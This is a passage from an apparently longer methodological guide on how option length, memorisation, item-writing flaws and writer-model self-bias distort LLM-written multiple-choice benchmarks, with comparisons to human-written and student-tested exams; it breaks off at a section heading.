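A rule that beats chance shows that a cue exists. To find out whether models follow it, a researcher has to change the cue and hold everything else constant. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, did this with MMLU. GPT-4o lengthened the options without adding hints, so that "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". Seven models then answered versions in which only the key, or only one distractor, was longer:

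| Model | One longer distractor | Original | Longer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 85.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 76.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 65.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.6% | 85.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6% | 73.7% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.3% | 60.3% | 89.0% |

Every model scored higher with a longer key and lower with a longer distractor. The score of the weakest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, changed the most. With longer keys, it came within a point of GPT-4o, which had led it by 25 points on the original questions.

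The length of the answer options therefore affects how well the exam separates the models. The range of scores was 25 points on the original questions, 8.5 with longer keys and 47 with a longer distractor. Much of the 47-point range reflects how well each model avoids choosing a long distractor, so the widest range is not necessarily the best result.

GPT-4o had the right answers when it rewrote the options to change their length, so it could also have made the correct ones more convincing. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 rewritten examples by hand and found a problem in only one, so this probably doesn't explain changes of 20 points or more. All seven models answered without extended reasoning, and today's models may be less sensitive to length.

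Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested newer models, two of them with reasoning. The models saw a photograph and chose which of four descriptions fitted it. GPT-4o wrote each question in four versions: all options long, all short, only the key short, and only the key long. These are the results for birds and dogs when the descriptions didn't name the species or breed:

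| Model | Photographs | All long | All short | Short key, long distractors | Long key, short distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Birds | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | Birds | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Birds | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | Dogs | 86.1% | 75.6% | 55.8% | 97.8% |
| o4-mini | Dogs | 86.1% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dogs | 68.1% | 69.2% | 57.5% | 86.9% |

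A short key contains fewer visible details, which makes it harder to recognise, so the fairest comparison for the short-key version is the all-short version, where the key has a similar amount of detail. With longer distractors, GPT-4o scored 18 points lower on birds and 20 lower on dogs, and o4-mini scored 22 and 27 lower. Claude scored 12 points lower on dogs but no lower on birds. Longer distractors contain more details that could conflict with the photograph, so a model that compared every detail with the picture should have done better on them.

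The effect was usually smaller when the descriptions named the bird or dog. For example, GPT-4o's loss on birds fell from 18 points to 6. The preference for long options grew stronger when Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the images. Both results suggest that models rely on length most when they are uncertain of the answer. Weak models are uncertain more often, so a long correct option helps them most.

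Models don't always prefer the longer option. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all three distractors in text questions, models tended to choose the key, which was now the shortest option. Perhaps they favour an option whose length differs from the others, in either direction. A builder who tests a panel for length bias should include a version with a short key as well as one with a long key.

### Asking a close variant of the same question

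A model can also answer correctly because it remembers the question. BenchMarker searched the web for each question in its MMLU sample and found 45% of them. Ten models averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest. Memory could explain the difference, but questions that end up on study sites may simply be easier.

A close variant of a question tests this more directly, because it requires the same skill but changes details such as names or numbers. Zhao and colleagues replaced irrelevant nouns in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o's score fell from 86.7% to 79.5%, and Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 92.3% to 81.9%. Scores dropped more when the new nouns were further in meaning from the originals. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 83.5% to 82.0% with similar nouns and to 70.7% with very different ones.

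If models had only memorised exact wording, similar nouns should have lowered their scores almost as much as distant ones. Distant nouns may lower scores more because they make the problems strange to read, or sometimes invalid. For example, replacing "apples" with "clouds" in a problem about buying fruit leaves the arithmetic unchanged but makes the story nonsensical.

Kelly and colleagues tested variants of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Each original question has three variants that change names, order or visual details. The top 12 models scored about the same on the originals and variants, with differences of at most 4.5 points. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. The originals were also new, so the comparison reveals little about memorization.

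The results do show that one variant is a poor test of a skill. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting a given question right four times in a row. If its failures on related questions were independent, it would get all four questions in a family right every time in 77.4% of families (0.938⁴), and it actually did so in 80.5%. Failing one question was therefore only weakly linked to failing the others, which is hard to explain if the model lacked the skill.

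Some variants were much harder than the other questions in their family for nearly every model. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but got the other three questions wrong in only 11 of 324. A builder who had tested only that variant might have concluded that the models had memorised the original.

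Comparing each model's drop with the panel's is therefore better. If the panel loses 5 points on the variants and one model loses 15, the variants are probably a little harder and that model probably relied on something in the originals.

The calculation should pair each original question with its variant. Suppose a model answers 200 such pairs, getting only the original right in 24 and only the variant right in 10. Its score falls by (24 − 10)/200, or 7 percentage points. The standard error is about √(24 + 10)/200, or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 13 points, and the drop is only just distinguishable from chance.

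A builder can also check whether a model reads the question by taking a well-known question, changing one detail that changes the answer, and counting how often the model gives the old answer. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, models accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle.

### How much cues and writing flaws change the results

BenchMarker also checks items against 19 rules that educators have long used to judge multiple-choice questions. The rubric comes from a 2006 study of nursing exams. The rules fall roughly into three groups:

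| Purpose | Flaws that break a rule |
|---|---|
| Avoiding cues | Options that don't fit the stem grammatically; a key that repeats words from the stem; a logical clue to the key; a key that combines elements of the distractors; options of unequal length; absolute terms; vague terms such as "usually"; implausible distractors |
| Making the question clear | An unfocused stem; a problem that only the options make clear; ambiguous language; unnecessary information |
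| Keeping the format sound | More than one best answer; options such as "A and B only"; "all of the above"; "none of the above"; blanks to fill in; a negative stem; numbers out of order |

Some of these rules work less well for language models than for students. For example, a long stem with irrelevant details may be a deliberate test of reading.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues used a separate model judge for each rule. On benchmark items, the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human labels 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. On questions from university exams, it agreed 86% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.33. Flaws were so rare in the exam questions that a judge could have agreed with the labels 93% of the time by never flagging anything. SAQUET, the free checker mentioned earlier, had a higher kappa on the exam questions (0.48) but a lower one on the benchmark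 items (0.28). SAQUET's developers had tuned it on those exam questions, so its advantage may not extend to other exams.

The judges counted two or more broken rules in 83% of the items in the 12 benchmarks. Ten models averaged 75% on those items and 83% on the rest, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap is 9 points if each benchmark is weighted equally. The published differences of 9.8% and 12.2% look larger because they are relative.

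Flaws don't necessarily cause the whole gap, because flawed items may also cover harder material. Some of the comparisons also use very few items. TruthfulQA has only about a dozen items with fewer than two flaws. MMLU and SuperGPQA have hundreds of items in both groups, and their gaps are 6 and 12 points.

Flawed items also discriminated slightly less, with an average discrimination parameter of 1.27, compared with 1.33 for the others. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues describe the flawed items as more discriminating, but their own figures show the reverse. The difference is based on only ten models.

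To see whether flaws change how the ten models rank, the researchers removed the affected items and ranked the models again. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Removing the shortcut items left the ranking unchanged (1.000). Removing the items with two or more writing flaws lowered the correlation to 0.927, while removing the same number at random gave 0.986. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth.

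The top four models were within 2 points of each other on the full set, so the change among the leaders is a small one. The unchanged ranking doesn't prove that shortcuts are harmless, because BenchMarker flagged only about 12% of the items as shortcuts, and some of those were probably lucky guesses. The length experiments suggest that shortcuts could have a much larger effect on an exam in which the correct answer is usually the longest option.

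People wrote most of the questions in these 12 benchmarks, so the percentages don't carry over to exams written by current language models. The closest benchmarks to such exams are HellaSwag, whose wrong endings were generated by an older language model, and SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from language models. Every sampled HellaSwag item broke at least two rules. For SuperGPQA the share was 77%, compared with 90% to 97% for the benchmarks written by crowdworkers and researchers. The same checks work on any multiple-choice exam, but a builder should have people label a sample first, because the judges' agreement with human labels varied so much between benchmarks and university exams.

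## Checking whether a writer model's style favours its own answers

Any model that notices a cue can use it, but some of a writer model's habits may help only the writer. A model shows self-bias when it scores better, relative to other models, on an exam it wrote than on a comparable exam it did not write. This probably happens because the writer finds its own wording easier to understand, asks about subjects it knows well, or repeats the mistakes it made in the answer key. Only the wording counts as style, and it had the smallest effect in the one study that measured all three.

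### Measuring self-bias

A high score on its own exam doesn't show that a model favours itself, because the exam may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compared each model with a group of reference models that took the same exam:

relative performance = model's score / mean score of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on its own exam − relative performance on a human-written exam

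For example, a model that scores 60% on a human-written exam where the reference models average 50% has a relative performance of 1.2. If it scores 78% on its own exam and the reference models average 60%, its relative performance there is 1.3 and its self-bias is 0.1.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote exams in mathematics and language understanding. The human-written exams used for comparison were MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro. Mean self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

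The same seven models served as the reference group, so their relative performance on the human-written exam must average exactly 1. The 0.103 therefore means that models scored, on average, 10.3% above the group's mean on the exams they wrote themselves. For the same reason, memorised human questions can't have distorted the average, although they can distort a single model's figure. A statistical test suggested that two of the seven models had MATH in their training data and four had MMLU-Pro. This would raise their scores on the human-written exams and make their self-bias look too low.

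However, dividing by the group's mean doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. Suppose a strong model writes a hard exam, on which it scores 60% and a weak model scores 30%. The weak model writes an easy exam, on which it scores 85% and the strong model scores 95%. The writers' relative performances on their own exams are 1.33 and 0.94, which average 1.14, so the formula gives a mean self-bias of 0.14 even if neither model has any special advantage on its own questions. Some of the measured self-bias could have arisen this way if the stronger writers also wrote harder exams.

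### How much of it is style

Yuan and colleagues separated the three sources by changing one part of an exam at a time and measuring how much the writer model gained. The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects.

| Source | What they changed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The model reworded human-written questions, which kept their human keys | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
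| Topic choice | The model wrote the questions, but o3-mini reworded them and supplied the keys | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong labels | The model supplied the keys for human-written questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |

On an exam where the reference models average 70%, the style effect amounts to about 1.4 points in mathematics and 0.4 points in language understanding. That could change the order of two closely matched models but would hardly affect a comparison between a strong model and a weak one.

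The shares are only approximate. The three effects add up to 33% more than the measured self-bias in mathematics and 19% more in language understanding, so they must overlap or include some error. One possible reason is that the models made more labelling mistakes on the human questions than on their own, which would exaggerate the effect of wrong labels.

The topic test used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, instead of human annotators to save money. Two of the seven writer models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also from OpenAI, and o3-mini may share some of their mistakes and phrasing. The estimates for style and wrong labels don't have this problem because they use the human answer keys from the original benchmarks.

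The style test probably misses part of a writer model's style, because a model that rewords a human question keeps the question's structure and the meaning of its options. When the model writes a question from scratch, it also determines how much background to give and how the distractors differ from the correct answer.

### Why a shared labelling error helps the writer

If an item's key is wrong, a right answer is marked wrong, and the writer is the model most likely to give the wrong answer that matches the key. For example, a 100-item exam might have 12 wrong keys. The writer and a second model both get 80 of the other 88 items right. On the 12 faulty items, the writer gives the key's wrong answer nine times and the right answer three times. The second model gives the right answer nine times, the key's wrong answer once and a different wrong answer twice. The writer scores 89 and the second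 model 81, although the second model gave 89 right answers and the writer only 83.

Yuan and colleagues prove that models gain from their own keys on average. Let p_i(y) be the chance that model i gives answer y to a question. With T models, the average gain from using each model's own key, instead of a key from a model picked at random, is

gain = 1/(2T²) × sum over all i, j and y of (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

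A sum of squares can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer the same way. The gain therefore grows as the models disagree more.

The proof doesn't guarantee that every model gains on its own exam. Suppose model A answers 60° with probability 0.9 and 45° with probability 0.1, while model B's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A matches its own key 82% of the time. B matches its own key 52% of the time and A's key 58%, so B would do better on A's exam. A model that often changes its answer may show no self-bias even if many of its keys are wrong.

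### Pooling several writers

Yuan and colleagues' remedy has four steps:

1. The writers share their lists of topics and other question features, and each writer works from a merged list.
2. A randomly chosen writer rewords each question.
3. All the writers answer each question, and the original writer reviews their answers and reasoning before settling the key.
4. The final exam combines questions from all the writers, with more from those whose exams agree best with the pooled results.

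The weights in the last step start out equal. The program calculates every model's pooled relative performance, correlates each writer's exam with it, and gives more weight to writers with higher correlations. It repeats this until the weights converge.

Across three subjects and two methods of generating questions, the full remedy raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Mean self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. For one of the two methods, Yuan and colleagues also report self-bias after each step:

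| Steps used | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Key checks only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

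Rewording removed 11% of the self-bias in mathematics, 5% in language understanding and none in commonsense reasoning, which also suggests that style contributes little to it. Checking the answer keys removed less of the bias than one would expect if wrong keys were the main cause, but it left most of the wrong keys in place. In mathematics, it raised the share of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini.

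Pooling reduced self-bias the most, mainly because each model then wrote only a fraction of the exam. Equal pooling left a self-bias of 0.031 with three writers and 0.008 with seven. Weighting lowered these figures only slightly, to 0.030 and 0.005, so equal shares are nearly as good, and they are simpler. Weighting also gives more influence to exams that agree with the majority, so if most of the writers share a bias, it will favour their exams over a more accurate one.

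The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens. A builder on a smaller budget could pool the writers equally and spend the rest on checking answer keys. If the builder also uses cross-rewording, the rewording model shouldn't see the key. The published prompt includes it, which could lead the model to make the right option more obvious.

### When the author is also the judge

Style seems to matter more in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training text (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish). All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text rated its translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues turned the ratings into ranks, where 1 is best.

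Each model ranked first on its own texts. On Claude's texts, for example, Claude's average rank was 1.12, compared with 1.46 for Gemini and 1.51 for GPT-4.1. Claude came last on the other two models' texts.

Xu and colleagues measured self-bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative value means that the model favours itself. They also tested writing alone by having MetricX-QE, an independent scoring program, rate the translations, and judging alone by using human-written texts.

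| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

For all three models, judging produced more self-bias than writing, which fits Yuan and colleagues' result. A translation task has no answer key, so the judge's opinion takes its place. In both studies, a model's control over which answers earn points mattered more than its wording.

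Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because models showed more self-bias when they both wrote and judged than when they only wrote. The evidence for compounding is weaker than they suggest. Only Claude was more biased when it did both than when it only judged, and the last two rows aren't strictly comparable because the human-written texts differed from the models' texts.

The measure also exaggerates the self-bias of individual models, because it takes the other two as the standard. Suppose three models translate equally well, and two of them always put themselves first and the others joint second. The third judges fairly, so it puts all three joint first. Its self-bias is 1 − 2 = −1, even though it doesn't favour itself.

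Xu and colleagues attribute the writing effect to repetitive text. The models were told to vary their topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's repeated the same four-word sequence at least ten times. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini translated that text as an ordinary sentence about "various other activities".

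Such extreme repetition can explain only a little of the self-bias. The published percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition in 12 of its 89 faulty texts, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude. This difference of 4 to 7 texts out of 400 is small, and Claude still favoured itself even though none of its own texts had this repetition.

Subtler repetition seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 most varied texts out of every 200 and again had the independent program do the scoring. Using these instead of a random 50 shrank self-bias from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and moved it from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. Selecting varied texts therefore helps, but it requires generating four times as many as the exam needs.

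There are three likely reasons why a writer's style would have more effect here than in Yuan and colleagues' exams. A model that knows little Bemba has few ways of phrasing things, so its texts are more distinctive. A translation can also be better or worse in many small ways, whereas a given multiple-choice option gets the same mark however well the answerer understood the question. Finally, when the writer is also the judge, it may recognise and prefer its own phrasing.

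The results for other languages partly support the first reason. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed between −0.15 and 0.14. In a separate test with chatbot questions, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English or Korean but clearly favoured themselves in Bemba. But GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.21 in all three languages, so writing in a widely used language doesn't remove the problem for every model.

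Self-bias also matters less when the models differ greatly in quality. All three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order on their Bemba benchmarks. A builder comparing leading models should use a judge from a different model family than the writer, or questions that a program can mark.

### Separating favouritism from difficulty

BenchBench allows a simpler check, because every model on its panel answered every writer's exam. Zheng and colleagues took each model family's accuracy on its own items and subtracted its accuracy on other families' items. In English computer science, the difference was +2.6 points for GPT, −3.1 for Qwen and −9.1 for Claude. GPT seems to favour itself, while Qwen and Claude seem to do the opposite.

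But a raw gap reflects item difficulty as well as favouritism. If a family writes hard items, its own models and all others will score worse on them than on other families' items. Zheng and colleagues warn of this but don't publish a correction for difficulty.

A builder can correct for difficulty by subtracting the gap that the rest of the panel shows on the same items:

corrected gap = (family's accuracy on its own items − family's accuracy on others' items) − (rest of panel's accuracy on the family's items − rest of panel's accuracy on others' items)

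The rest of the panel's gap can be estimated from Zheng and colleagues' published averages, though rounding can shift a figure by 0.1.

| Family | Raw gap | Rest of panel's gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.9 | −1.2 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
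| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.5 | +1.3 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −2.4 | −6.7 |

GPT and Qwen have the same corrected gap, although their raw gaps were almost 6 points apart. Qwen's models did worse on their own family's items because those items were hard, but their scores fell less than those of the rest of the panel. Seven of the eight corrected gaps are within 1.5 points of zero, and with about 250 items per exam, chance could produce gaps of that size.

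Claude is the exception. Its items were somewhat harder than average, but that explains only about a quarter of its gap. The published figures don't show why Claude did so badly on its own items. It may have written more items in a format it handles poorly. A builder could check this by calculating the corrected gap for each format.

The correction can itself be biased, because the rest of the panel includes models that wrote some of the other exams. If they favour themselves, their scores on those exams will be too high. With eight families this matters little, but with two it would add one family's favouritism to the other's. Basing the correction only on models that wrote none of the items avoids the problem. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) does this with two sets of 40 programming tasks, built by separate groups of models. It used the scores of six models that had built neither set to estimate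 how scores on the two sets normally relate, and the builders' scores didn't depart systematically from that pattern. Six models are too few to rule out a modest bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses the same logic for judges, comparing a model's ratings of its own answers with independent human ratings.

When the models writing the questions don't control the answer key, self-bias may largely disappear. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) had Claude, GPT and Gemini models each propose 60 true-false questions about whether a software version meets a stated requirement. They discarded the writers' answers and used two independent programs to work out the key. None of the six models they tested did significantly better on its own family's questions, though GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher. Gemini scored 14 points lower on its own family's questions.

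These gaps are also raw, but we can check them quickly. If each family writes the same number of items and the items differ only in difficulty, the families' gaps should add up to zero, because one family's hard items lower its own gap and raise the others'. The average gaps within each family are +2.9 for Claude, +7.7 for GPT and −13.9 for Gemini, which add up to −3.3, or about −1 point per family. The simplest explanation is that Gemini wrote harder items and that no family gained much from its own. With only 60 items per family, this check could have missed an advantage of a few points.

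An average near zero can also hide a large effect on one model. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks with software tools, found an average raw gap of only 0.5 points, but individual gaps ranged from −19.0 to +28.2. glm-5.1 scored 71.9% on tasks from its own family and 46.4% on the rest. Removing its family's tasks lowered its overall score from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the third-placed model's.

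Dropping each model's own items takes little effort, but it leaves the models with different exams. If glm-5.1's family wrote easy items, every other model can still earn points on them, but glm-5.1 can't. To compare two models fairly, a builder should use only the items that neither model's family wrote.

These gaps don't separate style from topic, because the writers chose both. To measure style alone, a builder can take items with verified keys, have each writer reword all of them, and give every version to the whole panel. The corrected gap then shows whether a model does better with its own wording. This test needs many items. If rewording changes whether a model answers correctly on 6% of items, the standard error of the change in its score is about √(0.06/n), or 1.4 points for 300 items. That is as large as the style effect that Yuan and colleagues found in mathematics. Reducing the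 standard error to 0.5 points takes about 2,400 items.

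## Comparing LLM-written exams with human-written ones

Checking a model-written exam for cues, wrong answer keys and self-bias doesn't show whether people would have written a better one. Finding out requires comparing it with a human-written exam that tests the same skill. The two exams should have the same source material, guidelines, formats, quality checks and answerers, so that only the authors differ. If reviewers discard ambiguous items from the model's exam but not from the human one, the model's exam will look easier partly because of that review.

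Both exams also need to be fairly long. Item difficulty often has a standard deviation of about 0.2. With 50 items in each exam, the standard error of the difference in average difficulty is 0.2 × √(2/50), or 4 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. With 200 items in each, that threshold falls to about 4 points. Having a person and a model each write an item on the same topic can reduce the error further.

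### Two reading tests rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) came close to this design in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, two human-written reading-comprehension benchmarks based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting, adding or comparing numbers in the passage.

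Both benchmarks also include edits, small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model has the skill. A CondaQA bundle asks one question about four versions of a passage: the original, a paraphrase, a "scope" edit and an "affirmative" edit that removes the negation. For example, if a passage reports that a fire destroyed everything a musician owned except a guitar and a car, a scope edit changes what the exception covers, so that the guitar burns too and the musician can no longer play it. In DROP, a "compositional" edit adds a reasoning step to the question. A model is consistent on a bundle only if it answers every version correctly.

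GPT-4 Turbo did poorly with the instructions given to human crowdworkers, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts and checked 16 outputs after each promising change. For CondaQA, the prompt told the model to identify what is negated, remove the negation, work out what the negation implies, and then write a question. Only 37.5% of the resulting questions were valid, meaning they followed the original guidelines. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each a separate call to a language model. For DROP, listing nine kinds of reasoning and asking for a question of each kind also helped. A similar list made the CondaQA questions much worse.

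In the final samples, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of about 100 DROP questions were valid. The DROP prompt had scored 16 out of 16 in its last small check. A prompt with a true rate of 88.7% would get a perfect score on a check that size about 15% of the time, and trying many prompts makes a lucky result more likely. Exam builders should therefore measure validity on a fresh, larger sample once the prompt is final. Validity varied more among edits than among questions, with most paraphrases and affirmative edits valid but few compositional edits.

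Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then compared model-written questions and edits with human-written ones and chose which better met the specification. Gill and colleagues conclude that these judges generally preferred the model's work. The judges chose it more often in five of the six categories, but some margins were tiny. For CondaQA questions, they chose the model's work in 11 comparisons (35.5%) and the human-written work in 10 (32.3%). For compositional edits, the sixth category, they chose the human-written work much more often, by 34.4% to 18.8%.

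The preference looks much stronger, at 53.3% to 20.0% for CondaQA questions, if we count only cases where both the annotator and an author judged the model's version valid. But this excludes the model's failures while keeping the human writers'.

### Easier questions and a different ranking

Five models answered both versions of each benchmark. DROP accuracy is an F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer. All figures are percentages.

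| Answerer | CondaQA accuracy: human / model-written | CondaQA full bundles: human / model-written | DROP F1: human / model-written | DROP bundles: human / model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 | 28.0 / 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 | 34.0 / 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 | 60.0 / 76.0 |
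| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 | 28.0 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 | 22.0 / 44.0 |

The model-written versions were easier on average. Accuracy rose by about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP, and the share of fully correct bundles rose by 2 and 19 points, respectively.

The gap on DROP probably overstates how much easier the model-written questions are. On the sample of human-written questions, o3-mini scored 74.3 and Llama 50.5, but on the full set from which the sample came, they scored 84.3 and 70.9. Their scores on the model-written questions were only about 7 and 4 points higher than on the full set. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the human-written sample look low, and say that a bug isn't the cause.

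The questions in the two versions were also selected differently. DROP's human writers had to produce questions that an older reading model couldn't answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Gill and colleagues kept a model-written question only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer. This filter makes the answer key more reliable but also removes questions that people find hard.

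The evidence is mixed on whether LLM-written exams rank models the same way as human-written ones. The LLM-written DROP questions were much easier, but both versions put the five models in the same order by F1, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The LLM-written CondaQA questions were only somewhat easier, but GPT-4o moved from last place to first on accuracy, and Llama moved from first to last on full bundles.

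Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their CondaQA data give some reason for concern, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. The published percentages imply about 44 bundles in each version, so each bundle score has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Llama's 15-point fall is less than one and a half times the standard error of the difference.

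On full bundles, the three OpenAI models gained 9 points on average from the switch to questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, while Llama and Qwen lost 8. Self-bias within a model family could therefore explain some of the reordering. A builder could test this by having a model from another company write a third version.

### Why a clean item can test less

The human-written CondaQA questions tended to be much longer than the model's. Gill and colleagues add that human writers interpret the guidelines in slightly different ways and sometimes embellish, while the model follows the definition closely. Reviewers who check items against the definition will prefer the model's. But if every item follows the definition in the same way, a model taking the exam can pass by handling one simple pattern, and the exam misses the varied and awkward cases where the skill might fail.

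Filtering can also make an exam easier. Suppose a writer produces 100 sound questions, 60 easy and 40 hard, and a model checks whether each has a clear answer. It wrongly rejects 5% of the easy questions and half of the hard ones because it can't work out the answers. The filtered exam has 57 easy questions and 20 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 40% to 26%. Gill and colleagues suspect that their step-by-step prompts and filters may have improved validity but made the questions easier.

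Some of the human version's extra difficulty could also come from flawed items. People answer 91.9% of the original CondaQA questions correctly, so most must be sound, but flaws in the other 8% could account for much of the 7-point gap between the versions. To separate the explanations, a builder can apply the same filters to both exams and have a new group of people answer both. If people do equally well on both but models do worse on the human-written one, its extra difficulty probably reflects something that models can't yet do.

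### Exams taken by students

Many more studies have compared model-written and human-written items by giving them to students. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026), Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues put 15 items by senior faculty and 15 by a fine-tuned GPT model into a regular exam taken by 157 medical students. The students didn't know who had written which items.

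| Author | Items analysed | Mean p | Mean point-biserial correlation | Items with p above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 14 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 9 |
| Model | 15 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 6 |

None of the differences was significant, but with so few items the true gap in average difficulty could be well over 10 points in either direction. Hölzing and colleagues had also removed a faculty item with a correlation of −0.20, which would have lowered the faculty average to about 0.14. (Their abstract gives the faculty average as 0.19 instead of 0.16.) Neither group of items separated the students well, so the human items that the model matched were fairly weak. An education specialist had reviewed all the items, so the result doesn't show how the model would do without that review.

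Other medical exams give less favourable results. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 students took a test in which AI-written items had an average discrimination index of 0.19, significantly lower than the 0.29 for human-written items. This index is usually the share of the highest-scoring students who get an item right minus the share of the lowest-scoring students who do. It was below 0.20 for 56% of the AI-written items and 26% of the human-written ones. The five best items of each kind had fairly similar averages, 0.44 for AI and 0.49 for people. The averages for the five worst differed more, at −0.07 for AI and 0.11 for people, and three of the AI-written items had negative values.

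*Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* found a smaller gap, 0.24 against 0.28, which could be due to chance. The AI-written items were slightly easier, with an average p of 0.70 against 0.64. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* used the matched design, with a human item and a GPT-4o item on each of 24 imaging topics. Average p was 0.65 and 0.67. People chose the GPT-4o items from candidates it had generated, and had to prompt it again for two topics.

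A meta-analysis, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, could pool only two studies comparing the discrimination index of questions written by ChatGPT-3.5 and by humans. The index was 0.07 lower for ChatGPT-3.5 (95% interval from 0.34 lower to 0.20 higher), and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Results from the individual exams above also slightly favour human writers on this index, so a small disadvantage for models seems more likely than none, at least for the models tested.

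*Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education* (Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli, 2026), a larger review of 71 studies from 24 countries, doesn't change that picture much. AI MedEd Observatory's guide for teachers, *What Can AI Do in Medical Education?*, summarises the evidence as showing moderate difficulty, modest discrimination and many distractors that hardly anyone chooses.

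Expert ratings are a poor substitute for such trials. Seven faculty members rated chatbot-written questions for Abouzeid and colleagues, and their agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.016).

### What happens without human editing
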